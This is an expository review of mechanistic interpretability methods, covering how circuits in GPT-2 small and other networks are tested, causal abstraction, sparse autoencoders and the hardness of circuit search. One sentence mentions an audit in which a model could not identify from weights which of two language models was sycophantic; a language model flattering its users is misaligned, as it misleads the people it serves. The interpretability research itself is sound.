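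There are too many sets of heads to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst cases found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing something that can matter a great deal.

**Minimality** means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. A head passes the test if, for some set K of other heads, removing it after K changes the circuit's performance. K is removed first because those heads could otherwise compensate for the missing head. Every head passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

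A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers shows why faithfulness is not enough. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but removing random sets of components was enough to show that it was incomplete.

The circuit also includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the model's other main components, its multilayer perceptrons, running as usual. Removing all the perceptrons in layers after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

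### What later tests of the circuit found

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of particular connections between heads but had tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores were much higher, with a median well over 100%, which means the circuit put the right name further ahead of the wrong one than the model did. Other combinations of reasonable choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit put the wrong name ahead.

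The score also depends on how it is averaged across sentences. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the two sentences' percentages gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, so on many sentences the circuit does not behave like the model, even though the average doesn't show this.

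Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, evaluated circuits with three strict statistical tests. First, the circuit and the model should each outperform the other about half the time. Second, the performance of what remains after removing the circuit should be independent of the whole model's performance. Third, removing any connection from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a randomly added one. The IOI circuit failed all three tests, and removing about 20% of its connections reduced its faithfulness only slightly. Yet it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. So the circuit is far from arbitrary, but it leaves out parts the model can use and includes connections that contribute little.

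The most revealing test so far is whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its right answers. GPT-2 small is right 99.3% of the time, so the rule "choose the name that occurs once" agrees with it on 99.3% of sentences, even though the rule involves no attention heads and explains none of the errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore measured agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. With averages as replacements, the published circuit agreed with 99.5% of the right answers but only 15.2% of the wrong ones. It still got 0.956 on their version of the faithfulness score, where 1 is perfect.

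Errors tend to be close calls, so small inaccuracies in a circuit can easily change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, and the circuit still agreed with the model less often on the errors. They then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors. Restoring 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding heads at random, or shifting the scores towards the subject's name, did not work as well. This is good evidence that the original circuit left out computations that make the model choose particular wrong names.

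The choice of replacement activations also affected this test. With values from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors but only 91.2% of the correct answers. But in a small model that completes the documentation of computer programs, one automatically discovered circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

Even a circuit's size depends on how strictly one tests it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts how many connections a standard discovery method needs for the IOI task. In a normally trained model, reaching 70% faithfulness took 512 connections, and reaching 95% took 16,000. Anyone who claims that a behaviour depends on a small circuit therefore needs to report how much of the behaviour the circuit covers.

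### Relevance, role and organisation

Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. The organisation is how the roles of different parts depend on each other. Removing a transistor from the microprocessor can show that the transistor is causally relevant to running Donkey Kong, but it can't show that its role is to add two bits, or where the result goes.

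To establish a component's role, researchers need an experiment for which rival accounts predict different results. Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment on the duplicate-token and induction heads. They suspected that these heads signal the position where the repeated name first occurred, rather than which name it is. If so, swapping in activations from a sentence where the repeated name first occurs at a different position should disrupt the model's choice, while activations from a sentence with different names in the same positions should not. Changing the position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names had less than 8% of that effect. An ablation could not have separated the two accounts, because it would have removed both kinds of information.

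The evidence that name movers copy names is also fairly direct. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To find the organisation, researchers usually have to disturb several parts and compare the results. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice waiting to make a planned movement. Activity in an area on each side of the brain predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Together, these results show that either side can keep the plan going and restore the other through the connection between them, which silencing only one side could not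 have shown. Wang and colleagues likewise found the relationship between the name movers and their backups only after removing all the name movers together.

Like Williams and colleagues, Hu and colleagues warn against taking any one division of a network into parts for granted. Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism among attention heads, and a search limited to heads can only produce descriptions in terms of heads.

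### Testing a whole hypothesis

The methods so far test one part or one circuit at a time. In causal abstraction, the researcher writes the whole proposed explanation as a small program and checks whether the network responds to interventions as the program does. The procedure is:

1. Match each variable in the program to a place in the network.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run the program on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source.
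4. Do the same in the network, using the activations at the matching place.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs.

Such a swap is called an interchange intervention, and the usual score is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the program's. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the base carries a one and the source does not, so swapping in the source's carry makes the program output 32 instead of 42. If the activations hold the carried digit, swapping them should make the network output 32 as well.

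We can work out the score for the XOR network by hand. Suppose the program computes S, the number of inputs that are on, and outputs 1 only if S = 1. Although h₁ equals S, matching S to h₁ alone gives a score of 62.5%, because the program and the network agree on only 10 of the 16 pairs. For example, with the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 1), the program outputs 0, while the network has h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 and outputs 2. Matching S to both hidden units together gives 100%.

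The example shows why these scores are hard to interpret. A program can fail because the researcher tested the wrong part of the network, even though the network does compute the variable, and a program that matches the network poorly can still score well above zero. Even a perfect score can be weak evidence. Swapping both hidden units replaces the entire hidden layer, so the output has to be the source's output, and any program that gives the right answers and has a single variable between input and output would pass. The test is more informative when the swap replaces only a small part of the network and should produce an output that is correct for neither input, like the 32 above.

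Mueller and colleagues tried to find the carried digit in two language models. In Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, the best match scored 65%, which they describe as faint signs of success. In the smaller Gemma 2, the scores were no better than chance. Either these models do not compute a carried digit, or they store it in a form the methods could not find. The scores also cover only problems the models answer correctly, so a program could score well without explaining any of their mistakes. More than one program can pass the same test, and more data of this kind may not solve that problem.

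Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test whether the information a hypothesis leaves out is irrelevant. If the hypothesis is that a part of the network depends only on some feature of the input, the part's activation should be interchangeable between all inputs that share the feature. The researcher replaces the activation with one from a randomly chosen input that shares the feature, does the same throughout the network, and measures how much of the original performance remains.

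One hypothesis about the XOR network is that h₂ depends only on whether both inputs are on. If so, we can replace its value for (0, 1) with its value for (0, 0) or (1, 0) without changing the output. Both values are 0, so the output stays correct and the hypothesis passes this test. Another hypothesis is that h₁ depends only on whether at least one input is on. If so, we can replace its value for (0, 1) with its value for (1, 1), which is 2. But this changes the output from 1 to 2, so the hypothesis is wrong.

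A vague hypothesis passes easily. If the hypothesis is that every part depends on every detail of the input, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so performance cannot fall. The score is therefore meaningful only if we also know how much is irrelevant under the hypothesis. According to Miller and colleagues, the full method is also often impractical because it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

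### Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems that people already understand. Researchers can build such artificial networks with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Anyone can then check a method's explanation against the program. The two compiled circuits that Shi and colleagues examined passed all three of the tests that the IOI circuit failed, which suggests that the tests are strict but possible to pass.

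Even in a compiled network, which connections belong to the correct circuit depends on how the experiment replaces activations. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled network that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with zero destroys this information, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, then tested three automatic discovery methods that use replacements from other inputs, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

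The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes a network they trained to perform the IOI task with a circuit they had chosen. They used each discovery method to rank the connections by importance, and scored how often a connection from the true circuit ranked above one from outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should give about 0.5. For ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, they measured how much the discovered circuits' behaviour differed from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes.

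| Method | Finding the known circuit (1 is best) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating the effects from gradients, changing the input in steps | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Estimating the effects from gradients, changing the activations in steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching every connection separately measures each one's effect exactly, and it did best on GPT-2 small. On the network with the known circuit, it did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this could be because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, or because the effects of single connections do not predict what happens when many change together. A method can therefore get a good faithfulness score on one network and still fail to find the true connections in another. Because the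 two columns concern different networks, these results do not prove that the circuits found in GPT-2 small are wrong.

Later work has mostly improved the score that does not need a known answer. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that several new methods matched the 0.02 on GPT-2 small in a competition based on the benchmark, but they give no scores for these methods on the known circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks six discovery methods by how many of the published IOI heads they find. But Zhang and colleagues have shown that the published circuit leaves out heads that matter for errors, so a method could score lower for correctly including those heads.

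Known-answer networks are limited because people design them. Mueller and colleagues note that such tasks are relatively simple because someone has to construct the circuits by hand. There is no reason to expect backup heads, or heads that work against the right answer, in a compiled network unless its designer puts them in. Adding them would test whether a method can handle the features that made GPT-2 small so difficult to analyze.

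## Is there one smallest correct explanation, and can it be found?

More than one explanation can fit a network perfectly. For example, the XOR network that counts its inputs has hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. On the four XOR inputs, h₁ is above zero when at least one input is on, and h₂ is above zero when both are. If "above zero" means true, then h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". But the network doesn't determine which activations mean true. If "above zero" means false for h₁, then h₁ computes NOR, and the output is "neither NOR nor AND". The same choice exists for h₂, so the network has four correct descriptions as logic gates.

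These four differ only in their labels, but explanations can also differ in substance. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, keeping them small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. They tried both of the usual strategies, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting from an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither gave a single answer. With the first, they found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. With the second, they found several algorithms that got perfect scores on interchange interventions, and one algorithm could match several places in the same network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the result as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms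 and circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tested every candidate, so a poor search method cannot be why they found more than one explanation that works. The small number of possible inputs might be, since a Boolean function of two inputs has only four cases for an explanation to get wrong. A larger network has more cases, but it also has far more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that works is enough to predict or control a network, but learning how the network really computes requires stricter tests or several different kinds of test.

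### Matching any algorithm to any network

In causal abstraction, a program's variable may correspond to a combination of many units' activations. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They perform the interchange intervention on one of these coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map, usually a rotation, so that the network's outputs after these interventions match the program's.

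Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes worthless if the map can be any invertible function at all. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
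- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly speaking, the map can act as a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can look up the output the algorithm would give and convert it back to activations that produce it. The network itself need not contain anything like the algorithm.

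The XOR network shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the algorithm stores x₁ and then compares it with x₂. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), swapping x₁ makes both inputs 1, so the algorithm outputs 0. But the hidden units have the same activations for both inputs, so swapping them leaves the network's output at 1. No map, however complicated, can fix this mismatch. Large networks rarely rule out an algorithm in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore numerical rounding.

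They also showed that training can find such maps. Their algorithm for the missing-name task from the previous section had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with published versions from many stages of training. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet with a complicated enough map, the algorithm matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, when the weights were random. The theorem's fifth condition did not hold here either, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover.

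The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find the map, or that it will work on new inputs. In another experiment with a small network that compares pairs of objects, the scores for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the most complicated one was too small. On the missing-name task, the score was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data.

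### Which maps should count?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in an older philosophical debate. They argued that if we may pair the states of a physical system with the states of a program however we like, it is trivial to say that the system runs the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the theorem as a stronger version of that argument. They are still willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if the match is perfect, even through a strange map, because anyone who has the map can control the network by setting the algorithm's variable and get the predicted output.

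Geiger and colleagues deny that every such match explains much. People rarely want to understand only a fixed list of inputs and outputs; they also want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training. In Geiger and colleagues' example, a child sees two pairs of pictures of faces. The pictures in each pair are either the same or different, and the child has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. If the child judges each pair and then compares the two judgements, we can expect the same method to work when arrows replace the faces in one of the pairs. A map that works like a lookup table for faces gives us no basis for predicting what happens with arrows, which is the same failure as that of the maps that did not work for new names.

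Geiger and colleagues therefore want to restrict the maps when the aim is to explain. Many researchers allow only linear maps, partly because later layers can easily read information stored linearly. But some networks store information in other ways. For example, small recurrent networks that repeat sequences can encode a symbol's position in the size of its vector and its identity in the direction. Researchers who allow only linear maps would miss this mechanism, but if they allowed every map, they would find mechanisms everywhere. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general solution. Testing the map on new kinds of input helps with either choice, because the test does not require knowing in advance how the network stores information.

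### A linear map can also mislead

Linear maps can be misleading too. Suppose one layer of a network stores two numbers for every addition, and later layers use only the first. The first number, t, is the tens digit of the answer. The second, k, is 1 if the ones digits carry and 0 otherwise. For 27 + 64 = 91, t is 9 and k is 1.

We can rewrite the two numbers as k and r, where r = t − k. This map is linear, and t = r + k reverses it. In the example, r is 8. If we hold r at 8 and swap in k = 0 from a sum without a carry, t becomes 8 and the network outputs 81, matching a program that carries the one. The test succeeds for every pair of sums, although the rest of the network never reads k, because under this map changing k while holding r fixed also changes t. If we had chosen r = t − 5k, the same swap would have lowered the answer by 50.

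*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls such false matches parasite features. Each one combines a direction that separates the inputs, like k, with an unrelated direction that changes the output, like t. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always combine the two directions if they separate the inputs and outputs clearly enough, and that even a rotation can do so under stricter conditions.

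To show that this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues looked in a Pythia model with a billion weights for the rule that "is" follows a masculine subject and "are" follows a feminine one, which no competent speaker of English would use. A map that rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to just two coordinates produced a strong match between the model and the rule.

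Sutter and colleagues then returned to the carried digit, for which Mueller and colleagues had found a best match of only 65% in Llama 3.1. A slightly more flexible map gave a much better match. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions the map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. They could also use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10. The small drop is not conclusive by itself, because other parts of the model may compensate for what was removed (self-repair). Together, though, the two results make it doubtful that the model was using this feature to add.

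Sutter and colleagues also propose a geometric check. They move the activations to many points in the two dimensions and record the output at each one. For the false matches, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For a genuine match, in which a singular subject takes a singular verb, the two directions lined up, and each input already lay in the region that produces its normal output.

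### Two accounts of the same networks

Different teams have also reached competing explanations through careful work. One dispute concerned networks that learn to multiply in a group. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be carried out in sequence, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

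In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and compare the product with the matrix of every candidate answer. To score c as the answer to combining a and b, the networks take the matrix for a, then b, then the reverse of c, and compute its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries). This score is highest when c is correct. The method extends the one found in networks that add round a circle, because a rotation by an angle θ has a trace of 2 cos θ. The evidence came from the networks' weights and output scores, and from ablations.

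Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and described a different algorithm. On their account, the units use subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. A subgroup divides all the rearrangements into blocks of equal size, called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements of five objects by where they send the first object gives five blocks of 24. Different units work with different blocks, and together they narrow the answer down to one rearrangement.

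In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined such networks. They found structure that both teams had missed and used it to bring the two accounts closer together. To judge the explanations, they turned each into a compact proof of the network's accuracy, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had done for small transformers. The proof based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained on five objects, and checking it was about three times faster than trying every pair. They could not get a meaningful guarantee from either of the earlier accounts alone.

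This is a better way to settle such a dispute than another ablation, because an explanation that leaves out too much cannot support a strong guarantee. It does not prove that the new explanation is the only correct one, since a different explanation could support an equally good proof. More than half of the networks also did not reach the 95% guarantee.

### Dividing activations into features

The explanations so far assume that the researcher already has candidate parts or variables. A sparse autoencoder is a method for finding candidates automatically. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, often called a dictionary. If x is the list of activations and d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, then

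x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each f is zero or positive and most are zero for any one input. Training lowers the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total of the f's. Each direction is a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs that make its f large. According to Barez and colleagues, the method builds on decades of research on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 it was extracting features from models with billions of weights.

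The result depends on the method as well as on the network. Suppose a layer represents a blue square by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "blue" and one for "square", and represents red squares, blue circles and red circles in the same way. One dictionary lists blue, red, square and circle. Another lists the four combinations. Both have four entries and reproduce every activation exactly. For a blue square, the first dictionary needs two features with a value of 1 each, a total of 2. The second needs one feature with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours the combinations because their total is smaller, even if the rest of the network uses colour and shape separately.

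Hu and colleagues cite a study by Leask and colleagues (2025) as evidence that there is no unique way to decompose real models into features. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions that a first one had found, and many of them split into parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Larger dictionaries also contained information that smaller ones had missed. No dictionary size gave a natural place to stop dividing, but these findings don't make the features useless for describing a model.

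Hu and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that features can differ between separately trained sparse autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by adding up multiples of some directions. For example, north and east span the same flat map as north-east and south-east, although the two pairs share no direction. If this finding holds widely, a claim about the subspace is safer than a claim about a particular feature, but it is also weaker, because the subspace alone does not show which directions the network treats as separate.

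### When are two explanations the same?

To count explanations, we need a rule for when two of them are the same. The four logic-gate descriptions of the XOR network should probably count as one, since relabeling turns each into the others. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so they estimate equivalence from a sample. Their procedure compares two models without anyone having to interpret either:

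1. Make variants of each model by changing parts that lie outside its circuit for the task. These changes should leave the interpretation as it was.
2. Measure how closely a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model, and repeat with new variants.

If the two models share an interpretation, each model should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

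Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. They compiled each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it. Variants of the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore reflected how closely the programs were related, which a yes-or-no test of equivalence could not show.

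They then applied it to the missing-name task. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes use one circuit, while Pythia models of many sizes share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results are reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. However, to use the procedure, they need to know which parts lie outside the circuit. The errors of GPT-2 small showed that a published circuit can omit parts that matter. Changing those parts would alter the mechanism that the variants are supposed to preserve.

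### Minimal and minimum circuits

One possible way to choose between explanations is to take the smallest. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "smallest". A circuit is minimal if no smaller selection of its own parts would also do the job, and minimum if no smaller circuit anywhere in the network would.

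The difference is clear in a shortened version of an example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and four parts. Writing ⊕ for XOR, the parts compute:

A = x₂

B = x₁

C = x₁ ⊕ x₂

D = x₂

The network outputs A ⊕ B ⊕ C ⊕ D. Anything XORed with itself is 0, so A and D cancel, and B ⊕ C leaves x₂. The network therefore outputs x₂. To test a circuit, we keep some of the parts and set the others to 0. Of the 16 possible selections, four give the right output for every input:

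| Parts kept | Does removing any single part break it? | Minimal? | Minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Yes | No, because A alone is enough | No |
| B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the minimum circuit is not unique, since A and D do equally well. The table also shows how ablation can mislead. No part appears in all three minimal circuits, so no single part is necessary, but removing any one of the four from the whole network changes its output for some inputs. A researcher who removes one part at a time, and keeps every part whose removal does damage, would therefore keep the entire network and not learn that A is enough.

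### How hard is the search?

With four parts, we can test every selection. With n parts there are 2ⁿ selections, so the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³, far too many to test. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether a cleverer method could avoid testing them all. They studied plain multilayer perceptrons, treated each unit as a part, and analysed many versions of the search. In a basic version, the task is to take a network, an input and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u units that matches the network's output on that input.

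Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Some versions are at least as hard as questions of the form "Is there a circuit that works for every possible input?" These questions combine a search over circuits with a check of every input, and computer scientists think they are harder still.

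Many versions of the search remain hard even when the network has few layers. Accepting a circuit that is nearly the smallest often doesn't help either. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for many of the hard problems, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units or a fixed factor of the minimum. For the same problems, they also ruled out three kinds of approximation method that may occasionally fail or run slowly.

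These worst-case results show that no efficient method works on every network, but not that such a method would fail on a particular trained network. Training might produce networks in which small circuits are easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental record gives little reason to expect this. A good heuristic could also still find a small circuit, but it would be hard to know that no smaller one exists.

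Their analysis also helps explain why circuits can look better than they are. They distinguish local circuits, which match the network on a known set of inputs, from global circuits, which match it on all inputs. One kind can be harder to find than the other. A method may find a local circuit that researchers then mistake for a global one.

### What an efficient search can still guarantee

A more modest goal is a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one part known to be indispensable to it. Some of its other parts may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues found an efficient way to find one by binary search. The method lists the parts in some order. The whole list is sufficient and the empty list is not, so if the parts are added in order, at some point adding a single part makes the set sufficient. The search tests the first half of the list, then continues in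 whichever half must contain that part. For 144 heads, this takes about eight tests.

In the four-part example, if the order is A, B, C, D, the first two parts fail and so do the first three, so the search returns all four, with D as the breaking point. If the order is B, C, A, D, the first two parts succeed but B alone fails, so the search returns B and C. The guarantee holds but is weak, and the circuit's size depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

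Hadad and colleagues compare this with slower searches that have stronger guarantees. One such search removes parts one at a time, repeating until no single part can be removed, and the number of tests grows with the square of the number of parts. The resulting circuit is locally minimal, meaning that removing any single part breaks it. It can still be four times larger than necessary, as in the four-part network.

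That failure depends on parts cancelling each other, since A alone is sufficient but A and B together are not. If adding parts to a sufficient circuit never breaks it, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity, then every locally minimal circuit is also minimal. Suppose several parts could be removed together without breaking the circuit. Putting all but one of them back would leave a working circuit with a single part missing, which contradicts local minimality. Monotonicity also narrows the search for a minimum circuit, because if removing a small group of parts breaks the whole network, every sufficient circuit must contain at least one of those parts. Whether a real network has this property depends partly on the test of sufficiency. Cancellation is a realistic concern, since GPT-2 small contains heads that work against the right answer.

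The other weakness of ordinary searches is that they test circuits only on examples. In the XOR network, suppose we keep h₁ and set h₂ to 0. This circuit outputs h₁, which agrees exactly with the network on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). But if each input can change by up to 0.01, the sum of the inputs near (0, 1) can reach 1.02. The full network's h₂ is then 0.02, so the circuit's output is wrong by 0.04. If we tolerate errors of up to 0.1, the circuit is reliable only for changes of up to 0.025 per input.

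Hadad and colleagues obtain guarantees of this kind automatically. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then give the combined network to a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. The verifier checks that the two outputs never differ by more than the chosen tolerance. A second version keeps the circuit's input fixed and lets the removed parts take any activations they could have for inputs in a region, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of replacement values.

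They tested the method on standard image classifiers from verification research. The circuits it found kept their guarantees across the chosen regions, while even tiny changes to the inputs could break circuits that an ordinary search had selected from examples. Each proof can take a lot of computation, and a search needs many proofs, with more required for a stronger guarantee of minimality. The proofs also cover only the regions the researcher specifies, and they show that a circuit is sufficient there but not what any of its parts compute.

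## Which kinds of measurement are sufficient, and for which question?

A set of measurements is sufficient for a question about a network if it settles the answer. Whether it does depends on the question, how accurate the answer must be, and which class of networks is being considered. Any two networks in the class that agree on all the measurements must also agree on the answer, to within the required accuracy. The set is minimally sufficient if, in addition, removing any one measurement would make the rest insufficient. A circuit is sufficient in a different sense, which is that it gives the network's output without the network's other parts.

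A set of measurements is insufficient if two networks can have the same measurements but different answers to the question being asked. For example, the two XOR networks produce the same four outputs, but one counts its inputs and the other compares them, so the outputs aren't enough to determine which method a network uses. Sufficiency is harder to establish because we have to show that no such pair exists anywhere in the class of networks, and a simulation can support this only for the networks tested.

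Statisticians have a similar idea. If someone tosses a coin ten times to estimate its chance of landing heads, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because also knowing the order of the tosses would not improve the estimate. A minimal sufficient statistic keeps as little of the data as possible without losing anything relevant. Räz (2020), in *Understanding Deep Learning With Statistical Relevance*, proves that this notion is equivalent to one in the philosopher Wesley Salmon's account of explanation. On that account, one explains an event by sorting cases into groups in which it has different probabilities, and stops when further sorting would not change those probabilities. Räz connects this to neural networks through a theory that they implicitly learn to keep what matters about the input and discard the rest.

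Measurements are sufficient here if collecting them would be enough to answer the question. This is a stronger requirement than being a sufficient statistic, which lets a statistician discard the rest of the data already collected without losing information about the quantity being estimated. The full list of ten coin tosses is always a sufficient statistic, for example, but ten tosses cannot settle the coin's chance of heads.

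### A network with two weights

A network with one input x, one hidden unit h = a·x, and output y = b·h computes y = b·a·x. If the output for x = 1 is 6, then b·a = 6, but the weights could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or many other pairs.

| Measurement | a = 2, b = 3 | a = 1, b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Output for x = 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden activation for x = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output while holding h at 1 | 3 | 6 |

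One output of this network is sufficient to predict all the others, but the weights can't be found from outputs alone. Measuring one hidden activation as well determines them. If h is 2 when x is 1, then a = 2 and b = 3. These two measurements are minimally sufficient, but the output when h is held at 1 is also minimally sufficient when paired with either of them, so there is no single smallest set, just as there was no single smallest circuit.

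The answer also depends on the class of networks and the accuracy of the measurement. If the hidden unit might have a bias, one output is no longer enough to predict the others, but two are. If the reading of h could be off by 0.1, b could be anywhere from 2.86 to 3.16, which rules out 6 but doesn't determine b to two decimal places.

Gao and Ganguli suggested studying the whole space of networks that solve a task, to find which observable features they all share and which vary. They asked whether the shared features are the ones to measure in brains. Measuring a shared feature can show that a network is not in this space, but finding out which network in the space it is requires measuring features that vary.

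By this definition, the weights and layout of an artificial network are sufficient for every question about its outputs, activations and responses to interventions. The answers can still be hard to find, as when GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic. Sufficient data is therefore necessary for understanding a network but does not guarantee it. To learn which questions can be answered with less complete data, researchers take a network they know completely, hide part of it, and check whether an analyst could still get the right answer.

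### The right activity from the wrong dynamics

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, did this with recurrent networks, whose units influence one another over time. The networks had to keep a running total of an input. A single unit's response to its input decays at a rate set by its time constant, τ, so the network needs some way to retain the input for longer.

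The comparison was between two network designs for remembering a total, a line attractor and a feedforward chain. In a line attractor, one pattern of activity across the units feeds back on itself just strongly enough to cancel its own decay, so the total stays constant. In a feedforward chain, each pattern passes the signal to the next and none sustains itself, so the memory lasts only as long as the signal takes to travel down the chain.

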